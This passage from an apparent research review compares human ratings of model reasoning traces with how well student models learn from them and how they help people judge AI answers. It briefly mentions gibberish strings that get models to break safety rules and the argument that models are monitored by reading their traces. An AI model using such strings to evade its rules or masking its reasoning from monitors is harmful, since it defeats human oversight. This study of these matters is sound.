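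The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. Each question comes with a list of dated facts about a person, some of them plainly false. One question asks which position Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a nineteenth-century Quebec politician, held while he was a member of the Canadian House of Commons. The correct answer is Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The researchers had four kinds of trace for it:

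- DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote a long trace that goes through nine positions, compares the dates of each with Chauveau's term, and keeps the two that overlap. One of the seven it rejects is President of Singapore.
- GPT-4o-mini summarised R1's trace in under 100 words, giving the dates of the term and of the two overlapping positions.
- GPT-4o-mini also wrote an explanation of R1's reasoning after the fact. In this case it went wrong, arguing that nobody can sit in both chambers and that only the premiership counts.
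- A program built a short trace by rule. It names the type of overlap and copies the two relevant facts from the list.

For the ratings, the researchers recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw the same five questions, with the model's answers and only one kind of trace. After each example, people rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. At the end, they answered three questions about workload, where a lower score is better.

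| Item | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped me see why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
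| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The rule-built traces ranked first on all six statements and R1's ranked last, but R1's scores are still above the midpoint of 3, so people found its traces more exhausting than bad. No participant compared two kinds of trace, so the differences can't come from seeing a neat trace next to a messy one.

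Some details call for caution. The explanations scored 4.29 for consistency with the facts, although one of the five rejects half of the correct answer. The companion paper reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries, which is odd given scores of 4.65 and 2.87. Each group saw only five texts. With 25 raters, the study can show that people disliked those five R1 traces, but it is weaker evidence about R1's traces in general.

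The researchers then trained four student models on each kind of trace: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. R1's traces led to the highest accuracy in every student except Qwen3-8B. The smaller Llama gained the most. The rule-built traces led to lower accuracy than the summaries and the explanations, so the order by accuracy was nearly the reverse of the order by rating.

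### The best-rated traces against no traces

That is a pronounced case of the no-advantage form of the gap, since the preferred text did worse than the text people rated lowest. Testing for the below-baseline form requires a comparison with students trained on answers alone. Bhambri and colleagues compared these students with others trained on the rule-built traces and with a third group trained on deliberately wrong traces. For the wrong traces, the program picked the wrong type of overlap and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. Chauveau's wrong trace, for example, cites the claim that he was Prime Minister of Albania in August 1874.

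They ran the same comparison on two other datasets. MARCO contains questions that people typed into Bing, with long passages to answer them from. The bAbI questions test simple skills such as counting and deduction.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
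| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

On CoTemp QA, the two small student models scored 7.5 and 5.1 points lower when trained on the correct traces, which people rated highest, than when trained on answers alone. This is the below-baseline form of the gap, with human ratings and model accuracy measured on the same kind of text. The test had 950 questions, so chance alone could shift the difference between two students by two or three points. The 7.5-point loss is very probably real, and the 5.1-point loss is likely real. Students trained on wrong traces scored only 3.6 and 0.9 points higher than those trained on answers alone, which may be chance, but 11 and 6 points higher than those trained on correct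 traces.

The effect nearly disappears in the larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost less than a point with correct traces and 3.6 points with wrong ones. On MARCO, correct traces helped Qwen by 23 points and made no difference to Llama. Qwen's baseline was only 3.4%, compared with 33.4% for Llama, probably because of something other than a lack of reasoning, such as answers in an unexpected format. People rated only CoTemp QA traces, so we don't know whether they would have liked the MARCO and bAbI ones.

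Correct traces may hurt because a student that has learned to follow its own trace will also follow its mistakes, as with the dropped parentheses. The Qwen student trained on correct traces named the right type of overlap for only 47% of the questions. Wrong traces don't help predict the answer, so a student trained on them can ignore them and answer from the question itself. If it does, it should score about as well as a student trained on answers alone. On CoTemp QA, all three students trained on wrong traces scored within four points of their answer-only versions. But on bAbI, wrong traces lowered Llama's score by 10 points, so students don't always ignore them.

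The students' own traces may also have been less wrong than the label suggests. According to the published scores, the two small students trained on irrelevant facts still cited the right fact for 57% and 74% of the CoTemp QA questions. Either the scoring gives credit for partial matches or the students hadn't fully learned to cite irrelevant facts.

Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers in these students, and concluded that the two are independent. A non-significant result doesn't establish independence, and for one student the test statistic was 2.93, not far below the 3.84 needed for significance.

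### Length, content and style

R1's traces differ from the rule-built ones in several ways at once, so this result doesn't show that students learn best from text people dislike. R1's traces are much longer, examine facts that turn out to be irrelevant, and have a rambling style, with remarks like "Wait a minute". The researchers also kept only the traces that had led R1 to the right answer, so R1's questions may have been easier on average than the full set.

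The comparison with the summaries is better controlled, because they cover the same filtered questions and reasoning. People rated the summaries about a point higher, but three of the four student models learned less from them. However, summarizing changes length, content and style together.

An experiment could separate these by training students on the following texts, all for the same questions:

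| Training text | Length | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's trace | Long | Full reasoning | R1's |
| R1's trace for a different question | Long | Unrelated | R1's |
| R1's trace rewritten in orderly prose, every step kept | Long | Full reasoning | Tidy |
| Summary | Short | Main points | Tidy |
| Summary followed by filler tokens | Long | Main points | Tidy, then meaningless |
| Answers only | None | None | None |

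If students trained on the orderly rewrite were as accurate as those trained on the original, R1's style would be irrelevant, and traces could be made readable without losing accuracy. If the padded summary worked as well, length would be enough, and if traces for different questions did, content wouldn't matter. Each student would need several training runs, since Bhambri and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies from run to run, and people would have to rate many more than five examples of each kind of text.

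Parts of this experiment exist already, in separate studies with different models and tasks.

### More computation, more alternatives, or just structure

A longer trace may help a language model by giving it more computation. The model does a fixed amount of work for each token it writes, so a longer trace gives it more steps before it answers. If the benefit comes from this extra computation, the trace could contain almost any words.

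In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 tasks and kept those that led to the right answer. They then compared LLaMA-2-7B trained on these rationales with the same model trained on answers alone. The rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When the researchers replaced the rationales with equally long sequences of meaningless "think" tokens, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm must have come from what the rationales meant rather than from the extra tokens.

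Other studies also suggest that length is not the main source of the benefit. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) reports that longer reasoning chains clearly lowered student models' performance, and that short to medium ones worked best.

R1's trace may also help a student by showing the search procedure, which is to check each position's dates against the term. The student can then apply that procedure to a new list. The rule-built trace for Chauveau presents the two relevant facts without showing how to find them. But the seven rejected positions in R1's trace are clutter to a person who can scan nine dates at a glance.

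This would also explain why explanations written by someone who already knows the answer sometimes make worse training material. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found this even though the answers were correct. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, training only on explanations of a given answer lowered performance, while mixing ordinary traces with explained or corrected ones raised it. A writer who knows the answer can leave out the search for it, and most of the human-written rationales in CoS-E and ECQA come from such writers.

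There is similar evidence from models that operate websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student that completed 41.5% of its tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning:

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full (about 1,000 characters per step) | 41.5 |
| None | 33.6 |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0 |
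| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8 |

Training on half the reasoning worked slightly worse than training on none, which suggests that length alone doesn't help. The student probably did worse because it learned to break off in the middle of a thought. In another run, the researchers let the teacher think for longer, and the student's score fell to 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning without showing it and wrote down something closer to a summary. That fits the weaker results from R1's summaries.

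The third possibility is that students learn the structure of a trace but not its meaning. Bhambri and colleagues explain the success of their wrong traces this way, since those traces had exactly the same form as the correct ones. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from experiments with mazes.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a task where software can check every line of the reasoning. A model has to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The teacher is A*, a standard search algorithm, rather than a language model. A* keeps a list of squares to explore. For each square, it adds the number of steps from the start to the number of rows and columns between that square and the goal, and it always takes the square with the lowest total. The trace records each square when the algorithm adds it to the list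 or finishes with it.

The researchers trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models trained on solutions alone, some on solutions with correct traces, and others on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct solution with the trace of a different maze. The researchers later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, which was already trained on a large body of text, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English sentences.

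The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. All the models in it trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, a standard method that produces mazes without loops. Depth-first mazes have longer corridors, and caves have open chambers and loops.

| Model | Training text | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Answers only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small, from scratch | Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
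| Small, from scratch | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Small models trained on traces from the wrong maze did as well as those trained on correct traces, and both did far better than models trained without traces. The models trained on wrong-maze traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. When the training mazes were of a different type, the model trained on wrong-maze traces solved 95.4% of the caves, against 62.1% for the model trained on correct traces. A second training run from a different starting point gave a similar result.

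Part of the swapped models' lead may arise because their traces are easier to write. A model writing a real search trace has to keep track of the maze, and one slip can derail it, while a model reciting a typical trace for no particular maze has less to get wrong. About 36% of the traces from the model trained on correct Wilson traces contained a malformed line, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. For the models trained on the other type of maze, the figures were 31% and 4%. Many runs also reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a solution.

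The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. When a quarter, a half or three quarters of the traces were swapped, the models solved between 60% and 65% of the Wilson mazes, fewer than models whose traces were all correct or all swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. This fits the idea that a student either follows its traces or ignores them, and can't safely do either when they are mixed.

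The results for Qwen3-8B were different. On depth-first mazes, training on correct traces raised its score by 21 points over training on answers alone, while swapped traces lowered it slightly. On caves, swapped traces did far worse than answers alone. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, noting that swapped traces greatly improved the model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes before training. But it improved just as much without any traces. They add that Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes, which would make answers alone unusually effective. Still, the content of the traces mattered for Qwen, the only model here that resembles those people use.

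The maze results also give little support to the idea that a longer trace means more useful work. Across all test mazes, the length of a model's trace was almost unrelated to the number of steps A* needed. On 100 grids with no walls around the start and goal, one model found a path only five times, and in many of its failures it kept generating text until it reached the length limit.

### The dispute over what traces mean

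Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a general lesson from these experiments. They object to calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking" at all. In their view the tokens before an answer may happen to make sense to people, because models learn from text by people, but nothing in the training requires it. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers without checking the steps. So the tokens' readability is no reason to trust the answer, and developers who want accuracy shouldn't insist on it. (DeepSeek's own attempt to make traces readable comes up in "Training a model for approval or readability".)

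As an alternative, they suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. A useful addition is any text that satisfies this condition:

P(correct answer, given question + added text) > P(correct answer, given question alone)

The condition doesn't require meaning, though a sound argument would also satisfy it. Kambhampati and colleagues point to strings of gibberish that can get models to break their safety rules, which shows that text can affect a model strongly without making sense to anyone. They call the proposal speculative, and it is more a description than an explanation.

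Much of their evidence comes from their own group at Arizona State University, which also produced the maze study and both rating papers. Their outside sources include a study by Li and others, in which student models trained on mathematical traces full of wrong calculations still improved a great deal over the untrained model. As with Qwen3-8B, a comparison with models trained on answers alone would be more informative.

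Other researchers think a trace works partly because of what it contains. Gandhi and others attribute the success of reasoning models to behaviors visible in their traces, such as checking results, backtracking and setting subgoals. Korbak and others argue that developers can monitor models by reading their traces and should preserve this ability. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the link between trace and answer can't be very strong if it needs so much protection. That doesn't follow, since a link can be informative today and still disappear under different training.

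Some of the best evidence for content comes from an attempt to destroy it. Companies that sell access to a model often don't want others to train on its traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the traces so that students learn little from them. These are the students' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

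| Training text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 30.1 | 57.7 | 74.9 |
| Rewritten traces | 5.9 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Answers only | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

The rewritten traces were barely better than no traces. If any text of roughly the right form would do, they should have kept most of the benefit, though the test is imperfect because the rewriting could have changed the form too. Form does seem to matter in some cases. According to *TraceForge* (2026), earlier work found that artificial traces could beat answers alone and sometimes even the original traces, but gave weaker results in programming, apparently because their style and format didn't suit the student.

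The two sides disagree partly because they studied different tasks. In a mathematics problem, the student needs intermediate results, and wrong or missing ones lead to a wrong answer. A CoTemp QA question requires looking up one or two facts, which a student can learn to do in a single step. Sprague and colleagues found the same division between tasks when models reasoned before answering without special training.

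The sides are also discussing different properties. A trace's content can strongly affect what a student learns even if it isn't pleasant to read. R1's account of Chauveau's career is correct and relevant, but people gave it the lowest ratings. The ratings show a preference for short text that is easy to follow, not that students learn from nonsense. Nobody rated the maze traces, so the maze results aren't evidence about what people like.

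### When researchers select for quality

If rationale quality affects how well students learn, then choosing the better rationales from a single teacher should help. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* by training students to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed signs of depression. For each post from a mental-health forum, the teacher wrote ten rationales. GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 10 on how well they identified symptoms and linked those symptoms to the standard diagnostic criteria, and the student trained on the highest-scoring one.

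The researchers tested all 27 combinations of three teachers, three students and three prompting methods. Selecting the best rationales raised accuracy in 26 of them, by 0.1 to 9 percentage points. For example, with GPT-4o as the teacher, Mistral as the student and a standard prompt, accuracy rose from 86.57% to 91.02%. Selecting the worst rationales often gave the lowest accuracy.

GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately with the judgments of two people with psychology degrees. The correlation was 0.57 for whether a rationale met professional standards, 0.43 for whether it matched the post, and 0.33 for whether it was reliable. The same two people also preferred the rationales the students wrote after training on selected text, and accuracy rose along with their approval.

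This conflicts less directly with the CoTemp QA result than it seems to. Song and colleagues selected for relevant medical content, while Bhambri's raters judged how easily they could follow the text. All ten candidates also came from the same teacher and prompt, so they probably differed less from one another in length and style than R1's traces did from the rule-built ones. The case resembles Wiegreffe's filter, where people favoured content once all the candidates were readable.

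Two details complicate this result. The students wrote their answer before the rationale, so the rationale could only have helped through training. The training labels were the teacher's own predictions. A rationale that ties a depressed person's post to the diagnostic criteria is more likely to come with the right prediction, so selecting good rationales may also have selected correct labels. Repeating the experiment with the true labels would show whether the rationales themselves helped.

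Zhu and colleagues show that keeping only rationales with correct answers is not enough, because training on such rationales still lowered accuracy on most of their tasks. They examined 100 questions that the student got wrong after training on rationales and right after training on answers alone. In 57% the student's reasoning was faulty, in 18% it was sensible but missed the point, and in 23% it only repeated the question. In one case, the student had to classify a news story about a computer company postponing a user conference. It wrote that the story was about the company's decisions and chose "Business", but the right label was "Science/Technology". A rater who didn't know the right label might well have approved of this reasoning.

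The harm was greatest on easy tasks. According to a line that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results, rationales help when a student trained on answers alone scores below about 84% and hurt when it scores above that. (The published formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus to match their data.) The losses on bAbI, where such students scored above 96%, fit this pattern, but the losses of the two small students on CoTemp QA don't. The line comes from one student and one teacher, so it is at best a rough guide.

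A better teacher doesn't necessarily produce better training material either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, used 11 teachers for a single task, diagnosing faults in a simulated hinge of the kind that unfolds solar panels in orbit. The teachers received the sensor readings and the correct diagnosis, and explained the diagnosis. Software kept only the rationales whose numbers matched the readings and whose labels were right. The same small student then trained on each teacher's rationales, together with 2,400 examples that had labels but no rationale. Here are four of the teachers, with scores in macro-F1:

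| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Rationales kept | Average length (characters) | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.503 | 2,044 | 672 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.383 | 687 | 436 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.582 | 122 | 579 | 0.589 |
| Hy4-preview | 0.489 | 169 | 1,215 | 0.390 |

Across the nine teachers with complete results, the teacher's own score was unrelated to the student's (rank correlation of −0.07). The number of rationales that passed the checks strongly predicted the student's score (correlation of 0.92). But the researchers had set a different budget for each teacher to save money, so this mostly shows that more training data helps. It remains open whether better teachers would produce better students with equal amounts of data. The two teachers with the longest rationales had the two worst students, which often failed to produce an answer in the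 required format. Length may be the cause, but two cases are too few to establish that.

A student trained on labels alone scored 0.868 on ordinary test data, higher than any of these students. It had 8,000 labelled examples, so some of its lead may come from the amount of data. When the researchers left out the 2,400 labelled examples and trained on rationales only, one student's score fell from 0.767 to 0.375. The students trained on rationales do quote sensor readings to support each diagnosis. An engineer might well prefer this to a bare label, although the researchers didn't ask any engineers.

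## Studies of people who answer with the help of a rationale

People also use rationales to answer questions, and a rationale that helps a person may not help a model. For example, shuffled sentences hurt Sun and colleagues' reader model but would hardly matter to a person. Usefulness to people is therefore separate from both preference ratings and the change in a reader model's accuracy. Researchers measure it as people's accuracy with the rationale minus their accuracy without it.

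This quantity also allows a fairer test of ratings, because we would expect raters to recognise what helps people, even though they may not know what helps a language model.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, measured human preference, human performance and model performance on the same texts, which were step-by-step plans for finding an answer rather than rationales. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 arithmetic and trivia questions, without revealing the answer. The 126 participants picked the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question. GPT-4o also tried to answer the questions with the same plans, as an agent with a calculator and a search tool. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after correcting for each person's skill.

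The table shows how often three signals pointed to the plan that helped people more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Arithmetic (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o's opinion of which plan would help people | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| Which plan helped the GPT-4o agent | 57.3 | 62.7 |

With about 150 questions of each type, these figures can vary by eight points by chance, so only the 62.7% is clearly better than guessing. People's preferences were no better at predicting which plan helped the agent (55.3% and 49.0%).

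The real agreement is probably somewhat higher. People used each plan only about seven times, so the plan that looks more helpful in the data must sometimes be the less helpful one, and even a perfect predictor would score below 100%. But Balepur and colleagues also compared people who happened to receive the plan they had picked with people who received the other one, and found little difference in speed or accuracy.

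One example question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films", and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but five of those who used it typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. This problem would have been hard to foresee without trying the plan.

### Answers before and after a rationale

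In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with rationales. Five people answered each question, read a model's rationale, and answered again, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They mostly analyzed StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. They avoided e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA because people already do better than models on them, so rationales would have little to add.

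They called a rationale "useful" if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and "not useful" if people were wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, they called it "unsure", since nobody could tell whether it had helped. The last column of the table shows people's accuracy after reading, which is the sum of the useful and unsure shares. All figures are percentages.

| Generator | Generator's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | People right after reading |
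|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 | 74.2 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 | 64.8 |
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 55.9 |
| All three | | 17.8 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 65.0 |

T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but had the largest share of rationales that were not useful. People who read its rationales did worse than the model, while people who read GPT-3's did better than GPT-3. With 458 test questions, the difference between 44.1% and 25.8% is too large to be due to chance. T5-Large was the smallest of the three models but the only one trained on all the training questions. It may have learned to predict the answers in this dataset without learning to explain them.

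On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15.3% of the rationales were useful and 54.9% were not. The most accurate model again had the largest share of rationales that were not useful.

The 35.0% of rationales classed as "not useful" includes both those that turned a right answer into a wrong one and those that failed to help people who were already wrong. The published shares don't separate the two. People's accuracy before reading was the unsure share plus the share of questions that went from right to wrong, so it could have been between 47% and 82%. The rationales may have raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points or lowered it by up to 17. The researchers collected the first answers, so they could have reported accuracy before reading.

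Some of the rationales did mislead people. Joshi and colleagues also wrote new questions related to the old ones, and people answered these before and after reading the original rationale. Useful rationales raised accuracy on the new questions, and those classed as not useful often lowered it. (The researchers turned this result into a training reward, which "Training a model for approval or readability" covers.)

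### How weak the link with model accuracy is

Joshi and colleagues also checked individual questions, to see whether a rationale was more likely to be useful when the model had answered correctly. They used Theil's U, which is the share of the uncertainty about one thing that disappears once another is known:

U = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

Here, U measures how much knowing whether the model was right helps to predict whether its rationale was classed as useful, not useful or unsure. A value of 0 means that it doesn't help at all, and 1 means that it predicts the class perfectly. On StrategyQA, U was 0.036 for the three models together, and the researchers described the correlation as close to none.

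That is a little too strong, because U stays small even when there is a noticeable relationship. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, and its rationales are useful for 61% of the questions it gets right and 39% of the ones it gets wrong. Most people would call that a real difference, but U would be only 0.036. U was 0.111 for GPT-3 alone, which corresponds to 69% against 31% in the same simplified setting, and almost zero (0.005) for T5-Large. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its rationales will help people, but the link seems to vary a lot between models.

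### Checklist ratings of the same rationales

Other workers rated the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties, including grammar, truth, conciseness and whether the text added new information. Joshi and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each property affected the chance that a rationale was useful. The table converts their results from log odds to percentages.

| Property | Chance of being useful if present (%) | If absent (%) |
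|---|---|---|
| Concise | 37 | 33 |
| Factually valid | 36 | 33 |
| Grammatical | 36 | 33 |
| Gives away the answer | 35 | 35 |
| Supports the model's answer | 35 | 35 |
| Adds new information | 33 | 37 |

No single rating made much difference, but combinations did better. The estimated chance rose to 53% for rationales with six of the eight properties, and the best pair was correct grammar and giving away the answer. People can copy a leaked answer just as a reader model can, so some of the usefulness measured here doesn't come from explanation.

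A rationale can also fail a checklist and still help. In the Al Capone example, the model's rationale dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and wrongly gave Capone's birth year as 1888. A fact-checker would reject it, but the dates still point to the right answer, "yes", and the researchers list the rationale as useful.

### Deciding whether to believe an answer

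People who use an AI system often have to decide whether to believe an answer it has already given, which is a different task from the one Joshi and colleagues set. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this task in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the explanations but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

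The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other four each also saw R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. All figures in the table are percentages.

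| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

People called the one-sided arguments helpful most often and the raw traces least often, but they judged answers about equally well with either. This is the no-advantage form of the gap, except that the readers were people instead of a model.

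This is less surprising given that people were asked whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Someone can follow an argument without being able to tell whether it is right. The ratings are odd in another way, because people rated DeepSeek V3's arguments highest for helping them understand R1's reasoning, even though V3 was not given R1's trace and so could not describe how R1 reached its answers.

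### Persuasive or informative

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their own figures don't support this for traces. With a trace, people accepted 75.0% of the right answers, up from 60.4%, while their acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. The difference between the two rates grew from 6 points to 21, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (In terms of d′, the measure of sensitivity used earlier, it went from about 0.16 to 0.57.)

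The claim fits the one-sided arguments better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so they were informative.

Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided arguments made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but in their table the summaries did too, by smaller amounts. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided arguments (46.9%), which matters if believing a wrong answer is worse than doubting a right one.

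These results come from about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each condition. If the judgments were independent, chance could easily move the difference in accuracy between two conditions by 10 points, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made eight judgments. The improvement in discrimination with traces and the advantage of the two-sided arguments could therefore both be due to chance. The 26.5-point difference in how often people called traces and one-sided arguments helpful is much too large for that. The study shows a clear difference in ratings without a matching difference in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference in accuracy in either direction.

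The researchers also split the judgments by whether the person had called the text helpful:

| Text | Answers accepted: helpful / not helpful (%) | Correct judgments: helpful / not helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 86.7 / 35.6 | 55.8 / 66.7 |
| Summary of the trace | 77.3 / 25.0 | 57.0 / 58.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 69.3 / 50.0 | 59.6 / 50.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 59.7 / 50.9 | 64.0 / 50.9 |

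People who found a trace helpful nearly always accepted the answer, but their judgments were correct less often than those of people who found it unhelpful. With the one-sided and two-sided arguments, people who found the argument helpful were correct more often. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions from any one of these differences in accuracy. The link between finding a trace helpful and accepting the answer is much stronger, but the influence could run either way, since someone who has already decided that an answer is right may be more inclined to say that the reasoning made sense.

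### More forceful explanations

The one-sided arguments in that experiment all came from the same plain instruction, whereas *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions from a short table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

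The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). With 80 people in each condition, the study would probably have detected a difference of more than about five points. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, whether its prediction was right or wrong. This looks like the acceptance bias that explanations produced in reader models.

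More persuasive explanations did not increase this effect. People followed the AI somewhat less with the extremely persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, and took longer to decide. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive style, though that difference could be due to chance.

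As in the energy forecast experiment, the explanations could add little because GPT-4o had only the facts that participants could already see. The results may not apply to explanations that supply knowledge people lack.

### Earlier tests of ratings against performance

Researchers compared ratings with performance before language models wrote most explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 65 people whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Each person used both versions.

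| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 37 | 63 |
| Right when the AI was right (%) | 78 | 81 |
| Right when the AI was wrong (%) | 63 | 48 |

Most people preferred the ingredient list, and similar majorities trusted it more and found it more helpful. But they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. Overall accuracy was about the same with both because the AI was usually right, but the gap would be wider with a less reliable AI. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have scored about 70% with the photographs and 64% with the list.

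The explanations themselves improved accuracy. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with only the AI's recommendation, and 46% with no AI.

The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had 183 people predict what the AI would decide, which forced them to study its explanations. Of these people, 62% preferred the photographs. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Preferences formed while studying explanations may therefore not carry over to people making their own decisions.

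Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked for a link between ratings and performance on individual items. Students with some training in computer science or statistics predicted how a model would classify altered film reviews or altered records of people's income. They saw explanations of the model's original decisions, such as the words that had most influenced a decision, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

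Ratings did not reliably predict whether a student's next answer would be right, but the estimates are imprecise. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and for the income records the range was −2.6 to +5.3. At the upper end of these ranges, accuracy could differ by 20 points or more between a very low and a very high rating, which would make ratings quite informative. Hase and Bansal note that their results do not rule out an association.

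Comparing types of explanation also doesn't show clearly whether higher ratings go with better performance. On the income records, students gave the highest average rating (5.36) to LIME, a method that estimates the weight of each input, and it was the only method that clearly improved their predictions, by 11 points. They gave the second-highest rating (5.10) to a combination of four methods, which improved their predictions by 0.3 points.

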